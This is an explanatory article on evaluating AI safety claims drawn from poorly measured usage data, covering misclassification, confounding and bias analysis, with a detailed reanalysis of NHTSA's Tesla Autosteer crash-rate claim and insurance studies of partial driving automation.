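# Judging Safety Claims from AI Deployment Data When Use of the AI Is Poorly Measured

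## What a safety claim from usage data has to measure

AI developers often claim that their products make some activity safer, and often support the claim with data from ordinary use rather than an experiment. Tesla, for example, publishes crash rates for cars running its driver-assistance software, and a chain of clinics in Kenya has compared clinicians' errors with and without an AI assistant. Much of this data is telemetry, which a deployed product records and sends back automatically. Telemetry is cheap and plentiful, and it comes from real conditions, but the systems that collect it were usually built to run the product, not to find out whether it prevents harm. Epidemiologists have worked for decades with records that have the same weakness, such as job histories and prescription databases, and most of the tools for judging these safety claims come from their field.

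To check the claim that an AI assistant advising doctors during visits cut errors by half, a reader needs a count of the errors, the number of visits in which they could have happened, a record of which visits involved the AI, and the error rate without it.

### The numbers behind "by half"

The count depends on the outcome category, the rule that decides which events to include. "Errors" might mean wrong prescriptions that a pharmacist caught, or any departure from guidelines that a physician found on rereading the notes, and an AI can reduce one without changing the other. Whether an AI appears to improve customer service can likewise depend on the outcome measured. *Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with an AI assistant for customer service agents at the Chinese retailer Alibaba. Customers gave better ratings to agents who had the assistant,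 but there was no significant change in how often customers came back with the same problem within three days.

A rate is the number of events divided by a denominator, which is an amount of activity such as visits, miles, hours or users. For example, 1,000 errors in 10,000 visits is a rate of 10 percent. The choice of denominator can change how large an improvement appears. Suppose a clinic sees 100 patients a day and its doctors err in 20 percent of visits, which makes 20 errors a day. An AI then halves the error rate per visit but also speeds up visits, so the clinic sees 125 patients a day. Errors per day fall only to 12.5, a drop of about 38 percent.

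The analyst compares the AI's rate with a benchmark, which is the rate without the AI. The benchmark might come from the same doctors before they had the AI, from colleagues who do not use it, or from a published national figure. Both rates have to count the same category of outcome and use the same denominator, and the patients should be similar. If physicians reread every AI-assisted note for errors, while the benchmark includes only errors that patients complained about, the comparison mostly measures the difference in how thoroughly people looked for errors.

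Dividing the AI's rate by the benchmark gives the rate ratio. With 10 percent against 20 percent the ratio is 0.50, a relative reduction of 50 percent. The absolute reduction is the difference between the rates, here 10 percentage points, or one error fewer in every ten visits. An AI that takes a rate from 2 in 10,000 to 1 in 10,000 also has a ratio of 0.50, and it prevents one error in 10,000 visits. Anyone who wants to weigh the benefit against the cost of the AI, or against new harms that it brings, needs the absolute figure. (Strictly, a share of visits is a "risk" and the ratio of two such shares a "risk ratio", but the arithmetic is the same.)

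### Four meanings of "exposed"

In epidemiology, an exposure is the thing whose effect a study measures, which here is the use of the AI during a visit. "Use" can mean that the AI was available to the doctor, that it was switched on, that it gave advice about the patient, or that the doctor followed the advice. Each definition covers fewer visits than the one before and gives a different error rate.

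The gaps between them can be wide. *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns* reports that at Penda Health, the Kenyan clinic chain, 47 percent of visits had at least one recorded use of the assistant eight months after its introduction. "Visits at clinics that have the AI" therefore outnumber "visits with the AI" by about two to one. *Performance of predictive AI-based clinical decision support systems across clinical domains* reviewed 50 studies and found only six that reported how often clinicians used the system, with figures from 45 to 89 percent of eligible cases. Four reported how often clinicians overrode its alerts, with figures from 12 to 38 percent. "Followed" can also cover different actions, since Alibaba's agents could send a suggestion unchanged or rewrite it first.

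The right definition of use depends on the question. A hospital deciding whether to buy the system should look at what happens when the AI is available, because it can offer the AI to its doctors but cannot make them follow its advice. A developer who says the advice itself is good needs to know what happened when doctors took it. Those results are harder to interpret, though, because doctors are more likely to take advice they already agreed with. If a user switches the AI off and something goes wrong a few seconds later, the analyst also needs an attribution window, the time after switch-off during which an event still counts as the AI's.

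Once the analyst has chosen a meaning of "use", the log still has to match it. Prescription databases can list a drug that a patient does not take, or miss one that the patient does take. *Drug exposure misclassification in pharmacoepidemiology* models both errors at rates of 10, 25 and 50 percent, in line with values from the literature. Similarly, an AI log can count an assistant that is open in a window nobody reads, or miss a doctor's questions to a different chatbot on a phone. *Directional AI Advice* (2026), an experiment that offered patients a chatbot, may contain an example of the second error. Physicians' estimates of how many of their patients had used generative AI before a consultation were well above the use recorded in the chatbot's logs. The physicians may have misremembered, or the patients may have used other AI tools that the logs did not cover.

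### What a faulty log does to the ratio

Exposure misclassification means recording AI use that didn't happen or missing use that did. A log's sensitivity is the share of visits that used AI that it records as AI visits, and its specificity is the share of visits without AI that it does not record as AI visits.

Suppose there are 20,000 visits, half of them with the AI. Doctors err in 10 percent of the visits with it and 20 percent of the visits without it, so the true ratio of error rates is 0.50. The log of AI use has a sensitivity of 70 percent and a specificity of 90 percent, so it lists 7,000 of the AI visits and wrongly lists 1,000 of the others. Those 8,000 visits contain 900 errors, 700 from the AI visits and 200 from the others, a rate of 11.25 percent. The 12,000 unlisted visits contain 2,100 errors, a rate of 17.5 percent. The measured ratio is therefore 0.64, and a 50 percent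 reduction in the error rate looks like a 36 percent reduction because each group includes visits that belong in the other.

Now suppose the same log still records 70 percent of real AI use in visits without an error, but only 40 percent in visits with one. This might happen if the software saves its record when the doctor closes the visit normally, and visits with errors end differently. Many errors that happened with the AI are then counted in the group without it, and the ratio falls to 0.40.

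| Log | Recorded as AI: errors / visits | Rate | Recorded as no AI: errors / visits | Rate | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Perfect | 1,000 / 10,000 | 10% | 2,000 / 10,000 | 20% | 0.50 |
| Catches 70% of use, wrongly marks 10% of non-use | 900 / 8,000 | 11.25% | 2,100 / 12,000 | 17.5% | 0.64 |
| Same, but catches only 40% of use when an error occurred | 600 / 7,700 | 7.8% | 2,400 / 12,300 | 19.5% | 0.40 |

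If the AI had no effect and doctors erred in 20 percent of visits with or without it, the log in the last row would still give a ratio of 0.57, an apparent 43 percent reduction in errors. If the log recorded about 53 percent of use in visits with errors, instead of 40 percent, its faults would happen to cancel out for the AI that really halves errors, and it would give the correct ratio of 0.50.

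Misclassification is differential when its frequency depends on whether the bad outcome occurred. This can happen even when the software works properly. *Information bias*, a textbook chapter from the International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), describes how people with cancer may search their memories for past exposures harder than healthy people do. Similarly, after a patient is harmed, a hospital might review the visit closely enough to find AI use that would otherwise have gone unrecorded. That would make the AI look worse than it is. The direction of the bias depends on who keeps the record and when.

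### Why "the true effect must be larger" is unsafe

Random errors in a usage log can shrink the measured difference between groups, so a developer may argue that the true benefit must be larger than the one in the data. The middle row of the table shows this shrinkage. The European Food Safety Authority's *Scientific Committee guidance on appraising and integrating evidence from epidemiological studies* calls misclassification non-differential when its probability is the same for people with and without the outcome. With some exceptions, such errors in measuring exposure pull an estimate toward no effect, which for a ratio means toward 1. This bias can be large. In *Causal Inference with Multiple Misclassified Exposures*, Murali, Barnatchez and colleagues (2026) estimated how much a bacterial infection harms lung function in young people with cystic fibrosis. The estimated harm was 79 percent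 smaller when they identified the infection from throat swabs, which are unreliable for this purpose, than when they used sputum.

The rule needs several conditions, however, and AI logs can easily break them.

One assumption is that exposure has only two categories. If a study instead sorts doctors into those who never, sometimes and often use the AI, purely random errors in the sorting can exaggerate the effect in the middle group, according to IARC's chapter.

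The logging errors must also be exactly independent of the outcome. Approximate independence is not enough, as *How far from non-differential does exposure or disease misclassification have to be* shows with examples. For another example, suppose the 20,000 visits had a much better log, which never records use where there was none and catches 95 percent of real use in uneventful visits but 93 percent in visits with an error. The ratio from this log is 0.499, slightly below the true ratio. That exaggerates the benefit only trivially, but it means we can no longer say that the data must understate the benefit.

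Errors in the log must also be independent of errors in other measurements. In *Challenges and pitfalls in analyzing, reporting, and interpreting health effects*, Cooper, Powers and colleagues (2026) give the example of people reporting both their exposure and their illness on one questionnaire. Someone who fills it in carelessly gets both wrong. A developer could create the same problem by having a language model label visit notes for both AI use and clinical errors, since a note with little detail would leave out both.

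*Bias magnification in ecologic studies* explains that the same non-differential error that shrinks an effect in data on individuals inflates it in data on groups. Suppose doctors use the AI in 80 percent of visits in one city and 20 percent in another, with error rates of 12 and 18 percent. Use differs by 60 points and the error rate by 6, so going from no use to full use would lower the error rate by 10 points. The log from the middle row of the table would record use of 58 and 22 percent. Recorded use differs by only 36 points, but the error rate still differs by 6, so full use would seem to lower the error rate by almost 17 points.

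Even when every condition holds, the rule is about averages. Whitcomb and Naimi (2020), in *Things Don't Always Go as Expected*, distinguish bias, which is a tendency over many imagined repetitions of a study, from error, which is how far one study's estimate lands from the truth. Jurek, Greenland and colleagues (2005), in *Proper interpretation of non-differential misclassification effects*, simulated the difference. In one set-up, half of 10,000 people were exposed, and exposure raised their risk from 1 percent to 1.5 percent, a true ratio of 1.5. The exposure measure had a sensitivity and specificity of 80 percent. Across 10,000 simulated studies, the typical estimate was 1.28, as the rule predicts, but 19 percent of the studies overestimated the true ratio and 9 percent pointed in the wrong direction. When the baseline risk was 10 percent instead of 1 percent, almost no studies overestimated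 the ratio. Chance matters most when events are rare, and the events in safety claims, such as serious crashes, often are.

So if the conditions hold and random error is not small, a developer can say at most what Jurek and colleagues allow, that the result is more likely an underestimate than an overestimate. *Addressing Critiques of the Evidence Linking Fluoride and Children's IQ* makes a similarly limited claim when it argues that an association found despite random exposure errors "may" be stronger than it appears. Even that claim needs some caution when the argument starts from a statistically significant result, because selecting significant results favours those that chance has inflated.

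A better response to a noisy log is to calculate what its errors could have done, which epidemiologists call quantitative bias analysis. The simplest version runs the example backwards. In IARC's formula, the true number of AI visits among the visits with errors is

(recorded AI visits − all visits × (1 − specificity)) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

Of the 3,000 visits with errors, the log in the middle row recorded 900 as AI visits. The formula gives (900 − 300) ÷ 0.6 = 1,000, which is correct. Applying the formula to the 17,000 visits without errors gives the correct count of 9,000, and the ratio returns to 0.50.

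The calculation is only as accurate as the two numbers that go into it. If nobody notices that sensitivity has dropped to 40 percent in the last row of the table, and the calculation uses 70 percent for all visits, the corrected ratio is 0.22. The true ratio was 0.50 and the raw data gave 0.40, so the correction made the estimate much less accurate. Greenland and Gustafson (2006), in *Accounting for independent nondifferential misclassification does not increase certainty*, add that allowing for independent nondifferential errors does not make us more certain that an association is in the right direction.

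Good values for sensitivity and specificity come from a validation sample, a set of visits in which someone establishes by other means whether the doctor used the AI. In *The Measurement Revolution*, Dell and Rambachan (2026) argue for such samples when AI models label the data. They explain that with a suitably designed sample, researchers can draw valid conclusions even when the labels are badly biased, because they can learn the errors from the sample without assuming anything about how the model makes them.

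Without a validation sample, an analyst can still try a range of values for the measurement error. *Quantitative bias analysis for mismeasured variables in health research* (Gerlach-Wood, Tilling and colleagues, 2025) describes ways to test many combinations of values or give each value a probability. It also describes tipping-point analysis, which finds how large the measurement error would have to be to overturn the result. Few researchers do any of this. The paper cites a review of 565 medical studies in which 44 percent mentioned measurement error, and 7 percent of those investigated it or corrected for it.

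### Which visits got the AI

Even a perfect log would not show why the AI was used in some visits and not in others. *Ambient AI Scribes and Emergency Department Documentation Burden* studied software at Stanford that drafts notes from recorded conversations. Physicians decided at each visit whether to turn it on, and the comparison group was every eligible visit in which they did not. Clinicians also determined their own groups in *Implementation outcomes of AI documentation support in routine clinical practice*, where those who kept using the AI formed one group and the rest formed the other.

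Confounding by indication is the distortion that arises when people use the AI in situations that were already safer or more dangerous. It can be large enough to account for an entire claimed effect on safety. Suppose 10,000 visits are simple, with errors in 5 percent, and 10,000 are complex, with errors in 25 percent, and the AI changes neither rate. Doctors use it in three quarters of the simple visits and one quarter of the complex ones. The AI visits then contain 375 + 625 = 1,000 errors, a rate of 10 percent, and the others contain 2,000, a rate of 20 percent. The AI appears to have halved errors, even though it had no effect and the records are accurate. If doctors instead used it when they were stuck, a useful AI could look dangerous. Analysts can remove the distortion in this example by comparing simple visits only with other simple visits, and complex with complex, but only if someone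 recorded which visits were simple.

Random assignment deals with this by letting chance decide who gets the AI, so simple and complex visits, and other differences nobody recorded, split about evenly between the groups. AI trials can still run into problems. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) lists several, including people in the control group who use an AI anyway and models that change partway through. People in the AI group may also ignore the AI. Researchers usually handle this with intention-to-treat analysis, which compares the groups as they were assigned, whether or not anyone used the tool. *From Tool to Teammate*, a trial of 70 physicians who diagnosed cases with an AI, included in its analysis the six who had departed from the instructions. If a trial drops such people, chance alone no longer determines who is in each group, and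 those who ignore instructions may differ from those who follow them.

The result is the effect of being offered the AI, which is usually smaller than the effect of using it because people who do not adopt the tool dilute the difference (*Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems*, 2026). The analysis needs only the list of assignments, not a log of use. Suppose random assignment gives doctors access to the AI in 10,000 visits, they use it in 60 percent of those visits, and using it halves their error rate from 20 to 10 percent. The group with access then has an error rate of 14 percent, against 20 percent in the control group, and poor telemetry does not affect the resulting ratio of 0.70.

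Ni and colleagues report both this kind of estimate for Alibaba and an estimate of the effect of actual use. In its simplest form, the second estimate divides the difference in outcomes by the difference in use, so 6 points divided by 0.6 gives the correct effect of 10 points. If the log records only 70 percent of the use, recorded use is 42 percent and the division gives about 14 points. Missed use therefore makes the AI look more helpful than it is, the opposite of its effect when the analyst compared individual visits.

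## The 40 percent crash reduction credited to Tesla's Autosteer

In January 2017 the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) reported that the crash rate of Tesla cars had dropped by almost 40 percent after they got Autosteer, software that keeps a car in the centre of its lane. Tesla cited the figure for more than a year as evidence that its driver assistance prevented crashes. Outside analysts eventually obtained the data and found that more than half of the cars had no recorded mileage for when Autosteer was installed.

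### A paragraph in a defect investigation

In May 2016 a Tesla Model S drove into a tractor-trailer crossing a highway near Williston, Florida, killing the Tesla's driver. The car was running Autopilot, Tesla's name for the combination of Autosteer and a cruise control that adjusts speed to the traffic. NHTSA investigated the 43,781 Teslas of that generation that had the Autopilot package and closed the case in January 2017 without identifying a defect.

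NHTSA's closing report, *ODI Resume* (2017), covers the crash rates in one short paragraph and a chart, which shows 1.3 crashes per million miles before Autosteer and 0.8 after. The rates include only crashes in which an airbag deployed. According to a footnote, they cover all miles after installation and "are not limited to actual Autopilot use". The report does not give the number of crashes or miles used to calculate them.

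Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, tweeted NHTSA's sentence the same day. In March 2018, after another driver died in a Tesla on Autopilot, the company said, according to Insurance Journal, that the US government had found that the first version of Autopilot reduced crash rates by as much as 40 percent. NHTSA had compared crash rates in two periods, and Tesla presented the difference as an effect of Autopilot.

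In February 2017, Quality Control Systems, a data-analysis company in Maryland, asked NHTSA for the data under the Freedom of Information Act. It sued in June, and NHTSA then refused the request, arguing that disclosure would harm Tesla competitively and expose the agency's internal deliberations. In September 2018 Judge Dabney Friedrich ruled for neither side but found both of NHTSA's arguments weak. She observed that the agency's analyst seemed to have just divided airbag deployments by miles. The government released the data that November, and the company published its reanalysis, *NHTSA's Implausible Safety Claim for Tesla's Autosteer Driver Assistance System* (2019), the following February. *New Analysis Challenges Bold Tesla Claims* recounts the lawsuit. It was published by Safety Research & Strategies, an advocacy group that often works with Randy Whitfield, the president of Quality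 Control Systems.

### Crashes without miles

NHTSA's spreadsheet lists 86 airbag deployments in 64.8 million miles before Autosteer and 192 in 235.9 million miles after it. The rates are 1.33 and 0.81 deployments per million miles, a ratio of 0.61, so NHTSA calculated the 40 percent reduction correctly from its data. The 95 percent confidence interval for the ratio is about 0.48 to 0.79, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the reduction, though the interval doesn't account for faulty records.

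The problem is how NHTSA counted miles. It had asked Tesla for each car's mileage at the moment it got Autosteer, but Tesla instead supplied the last odometer reading before installation and the next one after it. The public version of Tesla's answer has redactions where it may have explained why. Suppose a car had 5,000 miles on it at the last reading without Autosteer, 12,000 at the first reading with it, and 20,000 when Tesla last retrieved its data. NHTSA counted 5,000 miles as "before" and 8,000 as "after", and dropped the 7,000 in between, even though a crash during those miles could still count.

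Quality Control Systems grouped the cars by which mileage readings each car had. In this table, each pair of figures gives the number of airbag crashes and the miles driven in millions, and the rates are crashes per million miles.

| Mileage records | Cars | Before: crashes / miles | Rate | After: crashes / miles | Rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Complete: the two readings are identical | 5,714 | 32 / 42.0 | 0.76 | 64 / 52.8 | 1.21 |
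| Neither reading | 14,791 | 3 / 0 | – | 32 / 41.5 | 0.77 |
| Two readings with a gap between them | 8,881 | 36 / 22.7 | 1.59 | 45 / 63.2 | 0.71 |
| Only the reading after installation | 14,260 | 15 / 0 | – | 46 / 78.4 | 0.59 |
| Other | 135 | 0 / 0.1 | – | 5 / −0.1 | – |
| All | 43,781 | 86 / 64.8 | 1.33 | 192 / 235.9 | 0.81 |

NHTSA apparently assumed that the cars with neither reading came from the factory with Autosteer, and it counted all their miles as "after". That may be right for most of them, but three of these cars had crashes listed as "before", so they can't all have had Autosteer from the start.

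The 14,260 cars with only a later reading are a bigger problem. They must have driven some distance before that reading, but NHTSA assigned them no "before" miles and still counted 15 of their crashes as "before". Including the three from the factory-fitted cars, 18 of the 86 "before" crashes, about a fifth, have no matching miles. Leaving out those 18 crashes lowers the "before" rate from 1.33 to 1.05 and the reduction from 39 percent to 22 percent.

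NHTSA stated in another footnote that about a third of the cars had accumulated miles before installation. That is the share for which it counted any, 14,639 cars. By Quality Control Systems' count, the readings show that 28,904 had some. Under NHTSA's method, losing more of the early readings would have made Autosteer look even better. (The 135 leftover cars hardly matter, although for 11 of them NHTSA subtracted an odometer reading from zero and so counted negative miles.)

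Similar mistakes occur in drug studies. *Evaluation of Time-related Bias With Non-user Control* distinguishes studies that count the time before a patient's treatment as treated time from studies that leave it out. NHTSA probably counted driving before Autosteer as driving with Autosteer for some of the factory-fitted cars. For cars that had a gap or no early reading, it left out the earlier driving but still counted crashes that happened during it.

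### How far the missing miles could move the result

We can work out how much the missing miles could matter, even though nobody outside Tesla can fill them in. Horowitz and Manski developed a way of doing this for experiments where some participants' outcomes are missing. As *Addressing missing data in randomized clinical trials* explains, the analyst fills in the missing values with the worst case, then with the best case, and reports the range between the two results. This requires no assumption about why the data are missing, but the range is often very wide and includes the possibility of no effect.

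The same idea applies to missing miles. The 8,881 cars with a gap between their readings drove about 59 million miles in those gaps, 2.6 times the "before" miles NHTSA counted for them. At one extreme, every car got Autosteer at the very end of its gap, so all 59 million miles count as "before". The 86 "before" crashes then happened over 123.7 million miles, a rate of 0.70 per million miles, while the "after" rate stays at 0.81. Under that assumption, the crash rate rises 17 percent after Autosteer instead of falling by the 39 percent NHTSA calculated.

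If each car instead got Autosteer halfway through its gap, the crash rates are 0.91 before and 0.72 after, a reduction of 21 percent, roughly half of what NHTSA reported. At the other extreme, counting all the gap miles as "after" gives a reduction of 51 percent.

| Where the 59 million miles go | Rate before | Rate after | Ratio, all cars | Ratio, cars with miles in both periods |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
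| Nowhere (NHTSA) | 1.33 | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.89 |
| All to "after" | 1.33 | 0.65 | 0.49 | 0.59 |
| Half to each | 0.91 | 0.72 | 0.79 | 1.04 |
| All to "before" | 0.70 | 0.81 | 1.17 | 1.71 |

The last column uses only the complete cars and the cars with a gap, 14,595 in all. It leaves out the 18 crashes that have no miles and compares the same cars before and after. Even if we ignore the gap, as NHTSA did, the reduction among these cars is only 11 percent, and with an even split there is no reduction.

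*Bounding causal effects with an unknown mixture of informative and non-informative missingness* calls such bounds sharp when some possible version of the missing data would produce them. Getting a narrower range than 0.49 to 1.17 from the gap requires an assumption about when the cars got Autosteer. The reduction disappears if at least 79 percent of the gap belongs to "before" for all cars together, or at least 47 percent for the cars with miles in both periods.

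Quality Control Systems found that most of the gap comes from cars with very few recorded "before" miles, and concluded that NHTSA had undercounted driving before Autosteer much more than driving after it. That seems likely if the undercount is measured in proportion to the miles already counted. But we can't tell from this pattern where in the gap Autosteer was installed. A car with one reading at delivery and the next at 10,000 miles could have received it at any point between the two.

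The range would be even wider if it included the 14,260 cars with no early reading. If those cars drove an average of about 1,700 miles each before Autosteer, adding those miles to the even split would remove the remaining 21 percent reduction. This assumption is not extreme, because 15 crashes over the resulting 25 million miles would be a rate of 0.6 per million miles, about the same as these cars' rate of 0.59 after installation.

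The range of 0.49 to 1.17 differs from a confidence interval, a distinction that *Sensitivity analysis for causality in observational studies for regulatory science* also draws. If Tesla supplied ten times as many cars with equally poor mileage records, the confidence interval around NHTSA's result would shrink, but this range would stay about the same.

### The 5,714 cars with complete records

For the cars with a known mileage at installation, the crash rate rose 59 percent, from 0.76 to 1.21 crashes per million miles. Safety Research & Strategies presented this as the opposite of NHTSA's finding. These cars are the only group in which missing miles cannot distort the comparison, but I would not read the increase as the effect of Autosteer either.

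This group had only 96 crashes, so the uncertainty from chance alone gives the ratio a range of about 1.04 to 2.4. The group is also a nonrandom 13 percent of the cars. After installation, these cars crashed at a rate of 1.21, compared with 0.67 for the other three large groups together. Missing miles do not explain the difference, because adding them back would lower the other groups' rates further.

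Hackaday's *Does Tesla's Autosteer Make Cars Less Safe?* (2019), by a former government statistician, points to the cars that apparently had Autosteer from the factory, whose rate of 0.77 is almost the same as that of the complete group before it got Autosteer. If the software itself raised crash rates by 59 percent, the factory-fitted cars should show some of that increase. Hackaday suggests that the early adopters may have driven less cautiously or used the new feature more recklessly, or that the first versions had bugs. Pooling the "after" periods of the two groups reduces the increase to about 33 percent by the counts in the table, though Hackaday gives 37.

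The choice of cars may also have made Autosteer look worse. NHTSA studied only cars that eventually got Autopilot, so its data left out Teslas destroyed in crashes in early 2015 but included those destroyed in 2016. *Illustrating the structures of bias from immortal time using directed acyclic graphs* describes this kind of selection on survival. Of the 86 cars that crashed before Autosteer was installed, 83 were driven after it was installed, which is what we would expect if the destroyed cars were missing, though nobody knows how many there were.

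Quality Control Systems also fitted a logistic regression, a model of the odds of a crash, to the complete group. It treated each car's driving before and after installation as two separate observations and adjusted for the miles driven in each. The estimated odds of an airbag crash were 2.4 times as high with Autosteer, with a confidence interval of 1.57 to 3.8. Some news stories repeated the 2.4 figure.

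I trust the model's odds ratio of 2.4 less than the 59 percent, because the model found that driving more miles made a crash less likely, when it should make one more likely. Quality Control Systems suggests that cars may have covered fewer miles because they were off the road for repairs after a crash. Twice as many crashes occurred after installation as before it, so the unadjusted odds ratio is about 2.0. The cars also drove 26 percent further after installation, so adjusting for mileage should have lowered the ratio towards 1.6. Because the model linked more miles to fewer crashes, the adjustment raised it to 2.4 instead.

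The company acknowledged that the sign might mean even these records are too inaccurate to use, and wrote that it was "not in a position to judge the trustworthiness of the data per se".

Tesla responded that the reanalysis had "dismissed" all but 5,714 of the cars and covered about 0.5 percent of the miles that Teslas had driven by 2019. Whitfield answered that he had accounted for all 43,781 cars, according to Jalopnik's *Feds' Tesla Autosteer Safety Investigation Was Bullshit*. Tesla's objection is fair for the 59 percent increase, which rests on a small minority of the cars. But the case against the 40 percent reduction rests mainly on the other cars, and data from billions of later miles cannot show when those cars got Autosteer.

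### Installed or switched on

Even with perfect odometer readings, NHTSA would have been comparing crash rates before and after Autosteer was installed, regardless of whether drivers used it. That can be a reasonable comparison, as in an intention-to-treat analysis, but the miles were not randomly assigned to come before or after installation.

Smith (2018), in *Tesla's Fatal Crash*, calculated how effective Autopilot would have to be while on to account for the 40 percent reduction. Suppose drivers had it on for half of their miles, and those miles would normally have half the crashes. If Autopilot had no effect on crashes while off, it would have to prevent 80 percent of airbag crashes while on to cut the total by 40 percent. In Pennsylvania, about 20 percent of vehicles in reported crashes are struck from behind, which Autopilot could rarely prevent, so it would have to prevent practically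 all the other crashes. The assumption that half the miles have half the crashes is also generous, because Tesla's manual restricted Autosteer to highways and limited-access roads. If those miles would normally have had only 40 percent of the crashes, Autopilot would have had to prevent all of them.

Features other than Autosteer may have lowered the crash rate. Smith notes that Tesla added automatic emergency braking and blind spot warnings about half a year before it released Autopilot. Some of the "before" miles therefore lacked these features, while the "after" miles generally had them. NHTSA's report cites an estimate that emergency braking reduces rear-end crashes by 40 percent. Niedermeyer (2019), a longtime critic of Tesla, reports in *NHTSA's Flawed Autopilot Safety Study Unmasked* that the company originally called Autosteer a "convenience feature".

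Quality Control Systems points out that NHTSA could have asked for data on Teslas of the same models and years that never got Autopilot. If their crash rate also fell over the same months, analysts could not credit Autosteer with the drop. If analysts had known the mileage at each crash, they could also have followed each car's risk over time instead of dividing total crashes by total miles.

The crash counts may also be incomplete. NHTSA's published request to Tesla did not mention airbags, and it is unclear how Tesla would have learned of every deployment, such as one in a high-speed crash in a rural area where the car could not transmit. Airbag crashes are also hard to compare with national figures, because NHTSA does not generally track them when nobody dies. Smith roughly estimated from the Pennsylvania data that ordinary vehicles have one deployment per million miles, not far from Tesla's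 rate after Autosteer.

### NHTSA's account of its own comparison

In May 2018, during the lawsuit, NHTSA said that it had made only a "cursory comparison". According to the agency's statement, reported by Insurance Journal, the comparison did not account for whether drivers had Autosteer on and "did not assess the effectiveness of this technology". NHTSA had made the comparison to check whether cars with Autosteer crashed more often, which could have been a reason to investigate further.

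NHTSA was looking for defects, which may explain why it settled for quickly dividing crashes by miles. But the missing miles matter for that purpose too, because a "before" crash rate that is too high can hide the kind of increase NHTSA was looking for.

After the reanalysis came out, NHTSA said that it was reviewing it "with interest" and would comment as appropriate. Hackaday wrote that the agency had retracted its safety claim, but the agency's two statements narrowed what the number meant without withdrawing it. Smith, a law professor who studies automated driving, told Claims Journal that he saw an overworked agency rather than a scandal, and that its rough calculation "probably took on greater significance than anyone intended".

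By then Tesla had begun to publish its own quarterly crash rates, which it later revised. Since 2021, NHTSA has required carmakers to report severe crashes involving this kind of driver assistance. Goodall (2024) explains in *A note on Tesla's revised safety report crash rates* that the order did not require them to report how many miles their cars drove with the assistance on.

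## Insurance studies of cars fitted with partial automation

NHTSA's comparison of Teslas before and after Autosteer relied on poor mileage records and did not account for whether drivers had the software on. Studies with much better records can have the second problem too. The Highway Loss Data Institute (HLDI) and the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), two US nonprofits funded by car insurers, have studied several partial automation systems. These systems, like Tesla's Autopilot, steer within a lane and control speed while the driver keeps watch. HLDI and IIHS usually know whether a car came with the system, but not whether the driver was using it when the car crashed.

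### Claims per insured car

HLDI's claims data come from insurers representing 85 percent of private passenger vehicles in the United States, according to IIHS (2024). The denominator is the insured vehicle year, which can be one car insured for a year or two cars for six months each. The type of coverage that pays roughly indicates the outcome of a crash. Collision coverage pays for damage to the driver's own car, and property damage liability pays for damage the driver does to other people's vehicles and property. Three other coverages pay for injuries.

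A vehicle identification number does not show which optional features a car has, so HLDI asks the carmaker which cars have them. It then estimates how claim rates differ between cars with and without a feature, adjusting for the car's model and year, the state, and the driver's age, gender and marital status. HLDI's *2015–23 Mazda advanced driver assistance systems* (2025) describes the method and warns that people who pay extra for a feature may differ from other buyers in ways the data do not record.

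HLDI did not know which Teslas had Autopilot. IIHS's *Reality check* (2018) reports that HLDI therefore compared claims from before and after Tesla released Autopilot in October 2015 for all Model S cars with the necessary hardware. Collision claims fell by 13 percent, while claims under the other four coverages did not change.

The "before" period began in January 2015, so, as in NHTSA's comparison, some of it came before automatic braking. That probably doesn't explain the 13 percent fall in collision claims, because automatic braking mainly prevents damage to the car in front, and property damage claims stayed the same. We would expect collision claims alone to fall if the software stopped cars running off the road, but also if there were fewer scrapes while parking, and the October release included Autopark, which parks the car.

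### The BMW and Nissan results

HLDI had lists of equipped cars for its 2021 studies of BMWs from model years 2013–17 and Nissan Rogues from 2017–19. Rogues with forward collision warning and automatic braking had 8 percent fewer property damage claims than Rogues without them. Adding ProPILOT Assist, Nissan's partial automation, brought no further reduction. BMWs with the same two features had 13 percent fewer property damage claims, and those that also had adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the car ahead, had 25 percent fewer. Adding Driving Assistant Plus, which includes lane centering, made no further difference.

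An earlier version of the BMW study also showed no benefit from lane centering. Matt Moore of HLDI told Insurance-Canada.ca (2020) that this may have been because the feature is meant only for freeways, which are comparatively safe, and works only when the driver switches it on.

Cicchino (2024), in *Convenience or safety system?*, looked for a benefit that might not have been visible in the claims data. She used police reports from 17 states to study the same BMWs and Rogues, and counted only crashes that partial automation could plausibly prevent, those in which the car hit the rear of another vehicle or left its lane unintentionally. She analysed freeways and other limited-access roads separately from roads with speed limits of 35 mph or less. She estimated miles driven, the denominator, from odometer readings.

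The table compares cars that had partial automation with cars that had only the relevant emergency feature, which is automatic braking for rear-end crashes and lane departure prevention for the other crash types. "Freeways" includes all limited-access roads.

| Cars and crash type | Roads | Ratio of crash rates | 95% confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nissan, rear-end | Freeways | 0.74 | 0.55–1.00 |
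| Nissan, rear-end | 35 mph or less | 0.57 | 0.41–0.80 |
| Nissan, lane departure | Freeways | 0.75 | 0.56–1.00 |
| Nissan, lane departure | 35 mph or less | 0.69 | 0.51–0.93 |
| BMW, lane departure | Freeways | 0.89 | 0.68–1.17 |

Cicchino left out rear-end crashes for BMW because the cars with adaptive cruise control or partial automation also had better automatic braking. On some models, basic automatic braking worked only up to 35 mph, while the better version worked at all speeds. HLDI's 25 percent reduction may therefore have come from the better braking and not from adaptive cruise control.

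IIHS's president, David Harkey, concluded that partial automation is "a convenience feature like power windows or heated seats". Cicchino's paper states more carefully that there is "no convincing evidence" that the technology prevents crashes. How far apart those two statements are depends on how large a difference the studies could have been expected to find.

### How limited use dilutes an effect

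Suppose a fleet of cars would have N crashes if partial automation had no effect. A share p of those crashes would happen in miles that drivers travel with the system on. If the system multiplies the crash rate in those miles by R, the fleet has pRN crashes with it on and (1 − p)N with it off. Adding these and dividing by N gives

fleet-wide ratio = (1 − p) + pR = 1 − p(1 − R).

If p is 0.2 and R is 0.5, the fleet-wide ratio is 0.90. The system halves crashes while it is on, but the fleet shows only a 10 percent fall. (The formula assumes that the system has no effect while it is off, and that having it does not change where or how much people drive.)

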